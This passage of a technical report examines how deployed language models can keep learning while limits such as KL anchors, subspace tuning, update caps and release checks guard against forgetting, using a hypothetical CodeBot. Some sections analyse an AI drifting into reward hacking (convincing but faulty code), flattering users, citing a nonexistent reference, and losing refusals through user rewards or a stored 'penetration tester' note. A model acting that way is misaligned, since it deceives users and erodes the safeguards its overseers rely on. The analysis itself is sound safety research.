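where the columns of U are the protected output patterns, the columns of V are the protected input patterns, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The left bracket removes any part of the change that writes to a protected output pattern, and the right bracket removes any part that reads from a protected input pattern. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, 41 patterns remain free on each side. An update can then vary in 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent ways, compared with about 16.8 million for ordinary training.

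The restriction has to apply to the final update. Many training algorithms compute a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the error, and then rescale each part of it before changing the weights. In a small test that restricted only the gradient, 69% of the total weight change still fell in the protected directions.

Averaged over science, finance, pathology and medicine, ordinary training raised accuracy on the new subject from 71.0 to 75.8, but general ability fell from 81.0 to 37.6. With subspace tuning, accuracy rose to 75.7 and general ability fell only to 79.6. Subspace tuning therefore lost about 2% of the accuracy gain from ordinary training.

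This average is misleading because most of it comes from science, where both methods gained more than 17 points. On pathology, ordinary training gained 2.1 points and subspace tuning lost 1.0, so the limit blocked all of the learning. On medicine, both methods reduced accuracy. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a separate test on finance, ordinary training with a low learning rate scored highest of all, so the measured loss might be larger if the learning rates were better tuned.

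The benefit also shrinks in smaller models. After five passes through the science data, models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights lost 0.9 points of general ability under subspace tuning, but one with 1.7 billion lost 8.0. An older model with 7 billion weights learned science poorly with 99% of the channels protected. When the researchers lowered the protection to 90%, it forgot about as much as it did with ordinary training. This fits the findings on capacity, since a limit that pushes new learning into unused parts of a model works only if the model has enough of them.

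### Learning from the model's own answers

Training a model on its own outputs, called on-policy data, can reduce forgetting without any explicit limit. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from scores on its own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers from someone else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights, and on a simulated robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings. Among those that did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities, although none of them had a KL penalty.

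The proposed explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. Supervised training pulls the model towards the example answers, even if it already had an equally good solution.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on a small image task. The network is shown a handwritten digit, and any even digit is a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. If the network is shown a 4 and is already likely to answer "4", a training label of "8" is also correct but forces an unnecessary change. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the advantage comes from staying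 close to the original model, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

In the same small task, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. A developer can therefore monitor divergence on new data without testing every old skill. However, penalising the divergence does not always work, and it did not in the finance experiment. One difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues tracked a divergence averaged over the original model's answers, while the finance experiment penalised a reverse KL on text from another source.

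On-policy training can still cause a lot of forgetting. The chat experiments also used reinforcement learning, and without an anchor the smallest model lost 91% of its maths score, the middle one 40% and the largest 20%. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, which might have caused even more forgetting in the chat experiments.

### Dropping the penalty or moving its reference

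Some developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty because it discourages the model from exploring new ways of solving problems. As *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, leaving it out also lets the model drift further from where it began. That risk is easier to accept in training before release, when a company will test the result as a new model anyway. A deployed model that updates every few hours gets much less testing between changes.

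A milder option is to keep the penalty but reset its reference to the current model when progress stalls. This lets learning continue, as it did for CodeBot on the unfamiliar library. But unless someone vets each new reference, the anchor slows the model's total change without limiting it.

Subspace tuning can move its reference in a similar way, by recomputing every ten steps which channels to protect, using the current weights. Here the researchers measured the effect. Across the four subjects, accuracy on the new subject rose from 75.7 to 79.5, which is higher than ordinary training achieved, while general ability fell from 79.6 to 74.9. A company that mostly cares about the new task might well accept losing 4.7 points of general ability to gain 3.8 points on that task.

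### When a limit helps learning

A limit can improve a model when the reward is flawed. Users of CodeBot might reward code that looks right but fails later, and training would produce more of it. Researchers call this over-optimising the reward, or reward hacking. Shenfeld and colleagues note that practitioners use KL penalties partly to prevent it.

The formula for the best anchored model shows how this works. Suppose that 30% of CodeBot's original answers are working solutions, which earn one point from users. Another 0.1% are faulty but very convincing and earn 1.5 points, and the rest earn nothing. The formula then gives these shares:

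| β | Working solutions | Convincing but faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% |
| 0 (no anchor) | 0% | 100% |

Loosening the anchor helps at first because working solutions are common enough to benefit from a moderate push. Beyond some point, faulty answers take over because they earn a higher reward and the anchor is too loose to keep them rare.

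Whether the anchor appears to help or hurt depends on how one scores the model. At β = 0.25, the anchor blocks 44% of the possible gain in user reward, but working solutions rise by 64 points instead of falling by 30. A company that looks only at user ratings would conclude that the anchor blocks too much improvement and should be removed. These numbers come from an invented example, and if user reward tracked working solutions, there would be no reason to keep the anchor tight.

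A limit can also stop a model from fitting noise, which Riemer and colleagues suggest is why their loosest anchor slightly increased learning. This explanation is plausible for tasks with only 1,000 examples, but the improvement was 0.2 points on a weak measure.

The other possible benefit of a limit is preventing loss of plasticity. A network that trains for a long time on changing data can become worse at learning anything new, which is a different problem from forgetting. For example, some of its units may stop responding to any input, so training can no longer adjust them. A limit that keeps the weights in a healthy range could prevent this. A KL anchor would not necessarily do so, because it restricts the model's outputs and does not directly restrict its weights.

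The subspace experiments give weak support for this benefit. In every two-subject sequence where Chavan and colleagues compared ordinary training with subspace tuning, the restricted model learned the second subject better. But subspace tuning with regular recomputing also did better on single subjects, and a learning rate that was too high for ordinary training could explain the same results. The models also learned at most three subjects in a row, while a deployed model might go through thousands of updates.

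### Whether the cheap limits protect values

The limits that block the least learning may do so partly because they protect less. A full anchor on every prompt restricts any change in behaviour, including changes in what CodeBot refuses. The correct-answer anchor protects only a model's preferences among correct answers to stored maths problems, and by design leaves everything else free to change. To protect refusals similarly, a developer would need a stored set of harmful requests and a reliable way to judge which responses to them are acceptable. That is much harder than checking a maths answer, particularly when many of the people asking have good reasons.

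Self-generated replay has a similar gap. Text that a model generates from an empty prompt resembles web pages and code, and probably includes few conversations in which the model refuses a request for malware. A penalty on that text could preserve the model's general knowledge without protecting its refusals. A developer could add such conversations to the replay, but that would also block any useful learning about when to refuse.

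Subspace tuning does not depend on a choice of prompts, so it has a better chance of protecting behaviour that nobody thought to test. Two encouraging results have some bearing on honesty. When Chavan and colleagues taught an older Qwen model to use tools, its score on a test of avoiding common falsehoods fell from 47.6 to 39.5 with ordinary training but stayed at 47.6 with subspace tuning. In another experiment, a model trained on its own rewrites of medical answers started to cite a "reference solution" that did not exist, and subspace tuning made this much less common. But the experiments did not test refusals or whose interests the model favours, and it is unknown whether those depend mainly on the protected channels.

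Preventing accidental damage also doesn't help when users reward the change itself, for example by rewarding CodeBot for complying with requests it used to refuse. Reinforcement learning would tend to find the smallest change that earns the reward, but even that change would weaken CodeBot's refusals.

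## What slow or small updates cost when conditions change

The experiments so far used fixed tasks, so a model had as long as it needed to learn them. In deployment, software libraries, prices and fraud patterns change while a model is still learning, so one that learns slowly makes avoidable mistakes. How much slow learning hurts performance depends mostly on how fast conditions change and on whether the model needs new weights to keep up or can look up what changed.

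### How far behind a limited model falls

Suppose the best settings for CodeBot's weights move a steady v units a day, and a rate limit lets the actual weights move at most c units a day. The model keeps up if v is below c, but if v is above c, the gap grows by v − c units every day. With v = 3 and c = 2, even perfect training data would leave CodeBot 30 units behind after a month and 60 after two.

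Catching up with a sudden shift of size D takes D/c days, so a 60-unit shift takes 30 days under the same cap. The gap shrinks steadily over that time, so if harm is proportional to the gap, the total harm is the area of a triangle, D²/(2c), which is 900 unit-days in this example. Doubling the cap halves the total harm, while doubling the size of the shift quadruples it. If the best settings also keep drifting away at speed v during the recovery, catching up takes D/(c − v) days.

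*When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes abrupt changes, such as a fraud pattern that changes overnight, from gradual ones and from recurring ones, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Slow updates can be useless against recurring changes. Suppose the best settings jump back and forth between two points 10 units apart every five days. Under a cap of 1 unit a day, CodeBot moves only 5 units toward one point before the best settings jump back to the other. Its average distance from the best settings is 5 units, the same as if it stayed fixed anywhere between the two points. A cap of 4 units a day would halve that distance, and switching between two vetted versions would eliminate it.

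The period a limit covers also matters. A cap of 60 units a month allows the same total change as 2 units a day, but lets CodeBot adapt to a 60-unit shift at once. It also gives testers much less time to notice a bad update.

These formulas treat learning as movement along a line. Real networks have many good settings, and some small weight changes matter far more than large ones, so the formulas are a better guide to how the cost grows than to how large it is.

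### How old the model's information is

A release check delays learning even if it never rejects an update. Suppose each update takes R days to review, and a new version comes out every I days. On release day, the newest information in the model is already R days old. Just before the next release it is R + I days old, so the average age is

R + I/2

If a company updates its model every 30 days and reviews each update for 14 days, the model's newest training data is between 14 and 44 days old. The average is 29 days, which is the review time plus half the interval between updates. If a company releases every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, and needs another five hours between collecting the last data and releasing the model, the average is seven and a half hours.

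Cutting a day from the review lowers the average age by a day, while cutting a day from the interval between releases lowers it by only half a day. Releasing every five hours would help little if each version still needed 14 days of review. The average age would still be just over 14 days, and testers would have about 67 versions under review at once.

Late feedback makes a model's information even older. Someone may buy a product days after seeing the advertisement, and a model cannot learn from the purchase before it happens. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides this delay by the length of the change, and labels a ratio of 0.25 safe, 1 borderline and 2 unsafe. If the same ratios apply to the age of a model's information, an average age of 29 days is fine for a change that takes four months but far too old for one that takes two weeks. The ratios are only a rough guide, because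 the researchers picked them as test conditions.

Automatic checks take much less time than human review, but they can hinder a model when it needs to change quickly. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested an automatic gate that controlled how a forecasting model adapted to artificial data with sudden breaks. Over three runs, the model took an average of 140 steps to recover from a break with the gate and 117 without it. Recovery took only 20% longer with the gate, but error on the final test was about four times as high, so recovery time alone can understate the harm a check does. A gate that looked at only every 96th score did worse on both measures.

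### The loss that no schedule avoids

Some loss would remain without any limit, because a learner needs time to notice that something has changed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how much. They measure regret, the total extra loss compared with an imaginary learner that always knows the best settings in advance. They also put a budget V on how much the environment can vary, roughly the change in the loss function from each round to the next, added up over T rounds. In the worst case, the regret of the best possible learner grows in proportion to

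V^α × T^(1 − α)

where α is 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the shape of the losses and the kind of feedback. Dividing by T gives an average loss per round proportional to (V/T)^α, and V/T is simply the average speed of change.

A simple learner shows where the 1/3 comes from. Suppose it discards everything it has learned every m rounds. Noise in the feedback adds about √m to its loss in each stretch, or T/√m over all the stretches. Outdated information adds at most about V × m, because no change can mislead the learner for more than m rounds. Longer stretches reduce the first loss and raise the second. The total is smallest when m is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), and both losses then grow like V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If the world changes eight times as fast, the best m is a quarter as long, and the average loss still doubles.

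If the environment keeps changing at a steady speed, no learner can bring its average loss to zero. A rate limit can add to that loss. If the best settings move at speed v and the model can move only at a slower speed c, its accumulated lag after time T is (v − c)T²/2, while the unavoidable regret grows only in proportion to T. The limit therefore eventually causes most of the loss, unless the model reaches a point where it cannot get any worse.

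A fixed limit also suits only one rate of change. A limit tight enough to keep the model from fitting noise when conditions are stable makes it adapt far too slowly after a sudden shift.

The theorem assumes that losses are convex, or shaped like a single bowl, but neural network losses are not convex. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to nonconvex losses by adding up changes in the gradient instead. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under Lp,q-Variation Measures*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2017) use a measure of variation that is smaller when a change is brief or affects only a few inputs. This measure suits CodeBot because a new library changes the right answer to very few requests.

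If each update costs money to test, the developer also has to decide when the next one is worth paying for. *Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026) answers a similar question for devices that hold copies of a changing model on a server. A device refreshes its copy whenever the server's model has moved a set distance. A short distance means many refreshes, and a long one means more errors from an old copy. Balancing the two costs gives an interval between refreshes of about

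√(k ÷ (L × s))

where k is the cost of a refresh, L is the harm per round from each unit of distance, and s is the speed of change. If the world changes four times as fast, one should update twice as often. If testing becomes four times as expensive, one should update half as often. So a developer with cheaper tests can afford a faster schedule without testing any less thoroughly.

### What speed is worth in recommenders

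For years, companies have updated the live weights of recommender systems, which choose the ads and videos people see. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance built to do this. In one experiment, the researchers replayed a public record of a week of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and kept training it during the last two, copying the new weights at fixed intervals to the version that made the predictions. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

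| Refresh interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Refreshing every five hours loses about 35% of the learning gained by refreshing every half hour. Refreshing hourly loses about 8%, so refreshing more often than that adds little. All the gains are small compared with the starting score.

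The researchers then ran a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models. Over seven days, continual training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over ordinary batch training. This was a much larger gain than in the replay, but they don't say how often the batch model was retrained, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from faster updates.

ByteDance sends out new parameters for individual users and items about every minute but updates the shared layers of its recommendation model only once a day, and Liu, Zou and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the delay. They explain that the shared layers change slowly because they learn from everyone's clicks at once. They also contrast recommendation with language, whose patterns they say barely develop over centuries. That may be roughly right for grammar, but software libraries change much faster.

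*X-split Argus* (2026) reports a newer measurement from another system for predicting clicks. Its developers froze the model's weights and compared its prediction error with that of the existing production system for up to four days after the model's last training data. The model's advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, even though it still received each user's latest history as input. The developers now update the model daily. This takes little computing compared with serving it, but preparing the data, training and deployment still leave the model one to two days behind.

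At that rate, a monthly release with an average age of 29 days would lose about 1.5 percentage points compared with a fully up-to-date model. This assumes the decline stays linear for much longer than the four days measured.

### When retraining helps less, or does harm

Factories also benefit from frequent retraining, especially after sudden changes. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) compared models that retrained after every 5 batches, after every 100, or never. Retraining every 5 batches cut out-of-range predictions by about 80%. In another comparison, it reduced errors by 25% to 30% after sudden shifts, but only by 10% to 15% during gradual drift.

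Relying on old training data can reduce a model's accuracy more as the years pass. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting in District Heating Networks* (2026), eight models predicted heat demand in Munich. Retraining reduced their average error by 4.4% in 2021, and by a larger share in each later year up to 2024. Over the four years, retraining reduced one model's error from 30% to 19%, but made two others less accurate. Retraining didn't consistently help most in the years with the most detected changes, so the number of detected changes is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by retraining slowly.

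Developers can still use alarms to tell when an update is unnecessary. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that regularly retraining a malware detector made it much more accurate on average than leaving it unchanged, and that retraining it only after signs of change worked about as well as regular retraining.

*Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) favors periodically retraining insurance pricing models from scratch over updating them incrementally, because incremental updates often use only part of the data and because frequent changes are hard to make in a heavily regulated industry.

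In one driving benchmark, updating the model made it drive worse. *ContinualDrive* (2026) trained a planner, which chooses a car's path, on seven groups of data in turn. Training all the weights lowered its simulated driving score by 0.23, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and 93% of that drop came from the first update. Training small adapters instead lowered the score by 0.17, yet it brought the planner's predicted paths an average of 1.6 metres closer to the recorded ones. A company that measured only the paths would think a limit on updates was making the planner worse, even though the planner drove better in simulation without the updates.

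### Which changes need new weights

Language models can often adapt without weight updates, for example by following revised instructions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested when that is enough. In most of its experiments, eight methods were used to adapt the same model, Qwen3-8B, to the same sequence of changes. Some methods only rewrote the prompt, while others trained the weights or compressed new material into small add-ons. The table shows the most informative result of each type.

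| What changed | Rewriting instructions | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Large gain on finance, almost all gone after biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | Highest scores on changed facts, but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on average and mostly kept unchanged facts |
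| Slow trends in company reports | Predictions for later years got worse | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, from about 50% |
| Web tasks in which each step affects the next | Success on three-step tasks rose from 32% to 47% | Success on three-step tasks rose from 0% to 40% |

The case for updating weights was clearest when the model had to learn new subjects. Rewriting its instructions to cover biology displaced what they had contained about finance. Self-distillation, which updates the weights, worked better because a penalty kept each new version of the model close to the previous one, rather than to a fixed original.

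The same penalty did badly when facts changed, because it pulled the model towards its old answers, including those that had become wrong. It also failed to protect the facts that stayed the same, where the score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts much better, but it made the model less accurate on the company reports, where the reward was mostly noise. No single limit or training method suited every kind of change.

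The experiment on facts shows that rewriting a prompt is a clumsy way to store hundreds of changed facts. Because it did not include retrieval, in which a model searches a database or the web before it answers, it does not show that a model needs new weights to use those facts. A search tool can read the current version of a page, and updating that page leaves the others unchanged.

The company reports are also weak evidence. The model had to predict whether a share price would rise in the month after each report. It trained on each year from 2015 to 2020 in turn, which left fewer later years for testing each time, so the 62% is based on very little of the period.

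The web-task result shows that written notes can be enough for a model to build on its experience. It doesn't show whether instructions or weights are better, because the researchers wrote instructions for a 32-billion-weight model and trained the weights of an 8-billion-weight one. The smaller model also learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, which a deployed product might not have.

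### Where a rate limit is cheap and where it is costly

A rate limit does little harm when conditions change slowly compared with the age of the model's information, or when the model can get what it needs from outside its weights. If a library replaces a function, CodeBot can read the new documentation the day it comes out, as long as it checks. In the Munich study, two general-purpose forecasting models that took recent measurements as input beat the eight local models, even after the local models were retrained.

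Fresh input doesn't always make up for slow or small updates. The click model in *X-split Argus* had every user's latest history and still performed worse each day, presumably because the meaning of that history had changed. A limit on learning does the most harm when a shift is sudden, the model needs a new skill or habit, and mistakes accumulate quickly, as when a fraud detector faces a new kind of fraud. CodeBot would have a similar problem if its users moved to a programming language with few examples to look up. Documentation would help it with the syntax, but it might still write poor programs for months.

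Developers can partly make up for slow or small updates by letting one part of a model change faster than the rest, as ByteDance does. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a similar system for chip production, which pairs a stable main model with small modules that correct its predictions as conditions change, plus an extra correction that switches on only after an extreme shift. Developers could likewise give a language model a fast-changing add-on and update most of its weights slowly, with thorough testing. But even a small add-on can change what the model refuses to do, so developers would need to check each new version of it before release without slowing its updates.

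## What limits cost in personalisation

A limit that most users never notice can stop a model from ever learning what an unusual user wants, and an average over all users hides this. Stored notes and retrieval can make up for much of the loss when users want a certain style or format. They are less likely to do so when a model has to build a skill over months.

### One cap, three users

Suppose every CodeBot user has a private copy of the model, and the developer caps each copy at 0.7 nats from the reference model, averaged over that user's requests. A web developer likes short answers that are mostly code, which the reference model already gives 80% of the time. A teacher wants a comment on every line, which it gives 10% of the time. A blind programmer wants answers laid out for her screen reader, which it gives once in a thousand times. The success-rate part of the divergence sets the best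 rate each copy can reach:

| User | Reference model's rate | Best rate under the cap | Share of learning lost | Nats needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Teacher | 10% | 58% | 47% | 2.30 |
| Blind programmer | 0.1% | 17% | 83% | 6.91 |

The blind programmer's copy stays at 17% however much feedback she gives. Raising the cap to 6.91 nats for everyone would solve her problem, but that cap would be about thirty times larger than the web developer's copy needs. The AI developer could instead set a different cap for each user. It would then have to distinguish users with unusual needs from users trying to train away a refusal, and both groups' copies would be far from the reference model.

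### One shared model or many private ones

A single model that learns from everyone's feedback can serve people with unusual preferences worse. Suppose 90% of the people who send a certain request want a short answer, 10% want a long one, and nothing in the request shows which kind of user sent it. The reference model gives each kind of answer half the time. A short answer earns 0.9 points on average and a long one earns 0.1, so training without a limit produces only short answers, and the people who want long answers no longer get them.

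An anchor reduces this effect. The model still gives long answers 4% of the time at β = 0.25 and 31% at β = 1. A tighter limit on a shared model can therefore protect unusual users, and a company that loosens it to raise average satisfaction may make those users worse off.

Giving each user private weights avoids the conflict but takes more storage. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) puts a full copy of an 11-billion-weight model at 45 gigabytes, or 45,000 terabytes for a million users. A small adapter for each user takes 55 megabytes, which reduces the total to 55 terabytes. Each adapter can learn from only one person's data, which is a harder problem than storage.

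### Retrieval against private weights

The usual alternative to private weights is to retrieve the most relevant of a user's past records and put them in the prompt. Salemi and Zamani compared the two on LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks in which a model predicts what a particular person wrote or chose, such as a film tag or the subject line of an email. Retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92% on average, private weights in the form of adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. On these results, a company that banned private weights but kept retrieval would have lost about 7% of the combined gain.

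The adapters had little data to learn from. Users averaged 16 records each for tweets and 205 for news headlines, and adapters helped more when users had more records. They helped most with email subjects, where the data was private and probably new to the model. Even there, the best adapter raised the text-similarity score only from 0.335 to 0.343, while the best retrieval method raised it to 0.433.

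Private adapters do much better in newer experiments. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on six LaMP tasks, using a Llama model with 7 billion weights that had already learned each task from other people's data. A private adapter therefore had to learn only what set its user apart. The paper also introduced LINEUP, a method that trains a bank of 32 shared adjustments on many users. For a new user, LINEUP selects adjustments that suit the person's history and then fits eight private numbers, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter.

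| Task | Not personalised | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP | Retrieval's gain as a share of the adapter's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 | 55% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 189% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 | 13% |
| News headlines (similarity) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 | 40% |
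| Scholarly titles (similarity) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 | 47% |
| Tweets (similarity) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 | 93% |

Retrieval alone beat private adapters on news categories and nearly matched them on tweets, but it gained only about half as much as they did on three other tasks. On product ratings, retrieval's gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The 2024 finding that private weights add almost nothing therefore depends on the training method.

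LINEUP did best on every task, so most of what a private adapter learns seems not to be specific to its user. On film tags, the shared adjustments alone reached an accuracy of 0.634, and the eight private numbers added only 0.011. LINEUP also needs less data. With one record per user, it scored 0.560 on news categories, in an average that counts rare and common categories equally. A private adapter with one record scored 0.536, the same as no personalisation, and reached only 0.556 with the full history. These results don't show that a tight update cap is harmless, because using eight numbers restricts the ways a model can change but not how far its answers can move.

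### Which users need private weights

Private weights help some people much more than others. In *Fast and Accurate*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped LaMP users by how closely their past records clustered around one subject. In the group with the most scattered histories, private adapters tagged 52.7% of films correctly and retrieval 59.4%. Adding the adapters to retrieval lowered accuracy to 57.8%. In the group with the most concentrated histories, adapters scored 68.0%, retrieval 66.7% and both together 68.3%.

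The researchers then trained each adapter only on the core of a user's history and left the rest to retrieval. This beat retrieval alone in every group, by up to 6.2 points on film tags. Some of that margin may be luck, because they chose the best of nine ways to split the data using the same test scores. But the splits also worked on four other tasks, which suggests the benefit is real. A ban on private weights would therefore worsen personalisation more for someone with narrow, steady habits than for someone with scattered interests.

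These experiments probably overstate what an ordinary customer would lose, because most people would give a private adapter less to learn from. Yang and colleagues picked the ten users with the most data in each group, and one set of tests in *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) uses only the 100 or so users with the longest histories for each task.

A good average score can hide poor results for unusual users. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked on models for phones, which lack the memory to train an adapter. They instead trained a second network that produces an adapter directly from examples of a person's writing. They also counted how many users benefited. On product reviews and Reddit posts, the generated adapters improved the similarity score for more than three quarters of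 users in almost all tests. Scholarly titles were harder to personalise with any method.

The second network finds similarities between a new user and the people in its training data. Augenstein and colleagues expect both this method and examples in the prompt to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly. They think that only training on the person's own data would help such a user much. LINEUP should have the same weakness, since its shared adjustments also come from other people. If this is right, a cap most restricts private training for the users who need it most. The researchers did not test this.

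### Personalising a model repeatedly

The experiments above personalise a model once, but a deployed model might go through many rounds. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tried three rounds on models with about a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Each model had one adapter, which learned to classify central bank statements, then to answer school science questions, and then to solve arithmetic problems, with 500 examples per task. The researchers used no anchor or replay. After each round, they retested the models on all three tasks and measured the KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of unrelated test prompts.

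| Model | Average accuracy before training | After three rounds | Nats after finance | Nats after science | Nats after arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38.0% | 59.1% | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |
| Llama | 42.5% | 48.5% | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| Gemma | 40.4% | 32.0% | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |

(The accuracies before training follow from the gains that Paula and colleagues report.)

Training on arithmetic made all three models 11 to 21 points worse at it. The training answers contained only the final number, which may have taught the models to stop working through problems step by step. The divergence jumped in the same round, so a developer monitoring it would have had a warning even without an arithmetic test.

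That warning would be hard to turn into a cap, because a single cap can affect models as unevenly as it affects users. A rule rejecting any version more than 1 nat from the original would have stopped the arithmetic round in all three models and let Qwen and Llama keep what they had learned about finance and science. But it would also have rejected Gemma's finance round, which raised that model's average accuracy from about 40% to 52%.

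The order of the tasks mattered too. When the models learned finance first, the versions that diverged more were clearly less accurate (a correlation of −0.85), but when they learned arithmetic first, the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be chance. Paula and colleagues therefore treat divergence as something to monitor and don't yet recommend a threshold for intervening. They also trained the models on benchmark tasks, so the experiment is better evidence of instability under repeated training than of what happens when a model is fitted to a real person.

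### Whether context can replace new weights

The blind programmer can easily get around the cap by telling CodeBot about her screen reader, since the product can store the note and the vetted model can follow it with no change to its weights. A preference can therefore be very far from a model's usual answers and still be easy to satisfy through context. The difficult cases are tastes people can't put into words and skills that take practice.

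*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on dwarkesh.com, sets out the case that even these may not need new weights. Employers often say that a new employee needs six months on the job to become useful, but a model might be able to hold all of that experience in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Context windows have grown a lot, and models keep getting better at long tasks within a single session.

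The essay itself takes the opposite view, arguing that storing an ever-growing context would become too expensive and that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them apply it to new situations. It also points out that a model's lessons from a session go to waste if they never reach the weights, though written notes can save the ones that a person or the model has identified and written down.

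Long contexts also have practical problems. Augenstein and colleagues cite research in which models did worse as the context grew and gave too much weight to its beginning and end. Yang and colleagues found that retrieving four records more than doubled response times. Experience from a long project is especially hard to use through retrieval, because its lessons depend on each other. The reason a team abandoned a design may be spread over a dozen conversations, and a search that finds only two of them could mislead CodeBot.

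LaMP tests whether a model can match someone's tags, ratings and phrasing, for which a few past examples help a lot. It doesn't test whether a model gets better at a job, so it can't settle this argument. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes closer. In its experiments, rewriting a model's instructions to cover biology displaced most of what the model had learned from them about finance. If a company tightly limited changes to a model's weights but left its context unrestricted, it could probably keep most of the benefit of learning stated preferences and, judging by the LaMP results, often around half of the benefit of learning tastes. It would probably keep much less of any lasting skill, but the evidence for that is thin.

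Unrestricted memory also creates a gap in the protection. A stored note that a user is a penetration tester could make CodeBot comply with requests it used to refuse, even though its vetted weights haven't changed. The developer can at least read and delete such a note, or test the model with similar notes before release.

### Adaptation that users are better off without

The calculations so far count all blocked personalisation as a loss, but some of it would have harmed the user. Suppose a student gives CodeBot a high rating whenever it praises her code, even when the code doesn't work. An adapter trained on her ratings will praise everything. Her ratings will go up and she will learn less about programming, so a limit that prevents this leaves her better off.

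Flattery can affect shared models too. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. But people who dislike flattery can counteract it in a shared model through their own ratings. A private adapter learns from only one person, so other people's ratings can't correct it, and nobody can inspect a million adapters by hand.

Sui and colleagues warn that a user's history may contain bias or manipulation, and they recommend reviewing a personalised model's outputs and giving users clear controls. They also suggest that separating shared adjustments from private numbers could make auditing easier. A developer could test the 32 shared adjustments once, then check only eight numbers for each user. But LINEUP combines four adjustments for each request, so testing them one at a time would miss many of the 35,960 possible combinations.

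An update cap is a poor defence against flattery. If the reference model gives undeserved praise 5% of the time, the 0.7-nat cap allows that to rise to about 45%, but it limits the blind programmer's layout to 17%. The cap allows more flattery because the reference model already produces it more often than that layout. A release check for undeserved praise would target the problem directly and leave much more room for harmless preferences.

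Someone still has to decide which preferences count as harmless. A hobbyist writing a first program may want encouragement, know that it is only encouragement, and be more likely to keep going because of it. He would lose something useful if a limit blocked it. Limits on how far personalisation can change a model's accuracy are easier to justify than limits on its tone, so CodeBot could be as warm as he likes if it still tells him about any bugs.

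## What product testing does to the limits

A company can gradually loosen its own limits through a series of sensible product decisions, without anyone deciding to make its model less safe. Each decision is based on a test that detects the benefit of a looser limit but misses most of the harm. Self-interest eventually slows this down, because the company loses customers if its model forgets things. But the best limit for the product may be looser than safety requires.

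### What a test on live users can detect

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they give the new version to a random group of users, keep another group on the old one, and compare the two for a few days. Suppose CodeBot's developer compares the old anchor with a looser one, using two groups of 100,000 people. With the old anchor, 10,000 people send an annoyed follow-up message, and with the looser one, 9,700 do. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 130, so the gap of 300 probably reflects a real improvement.

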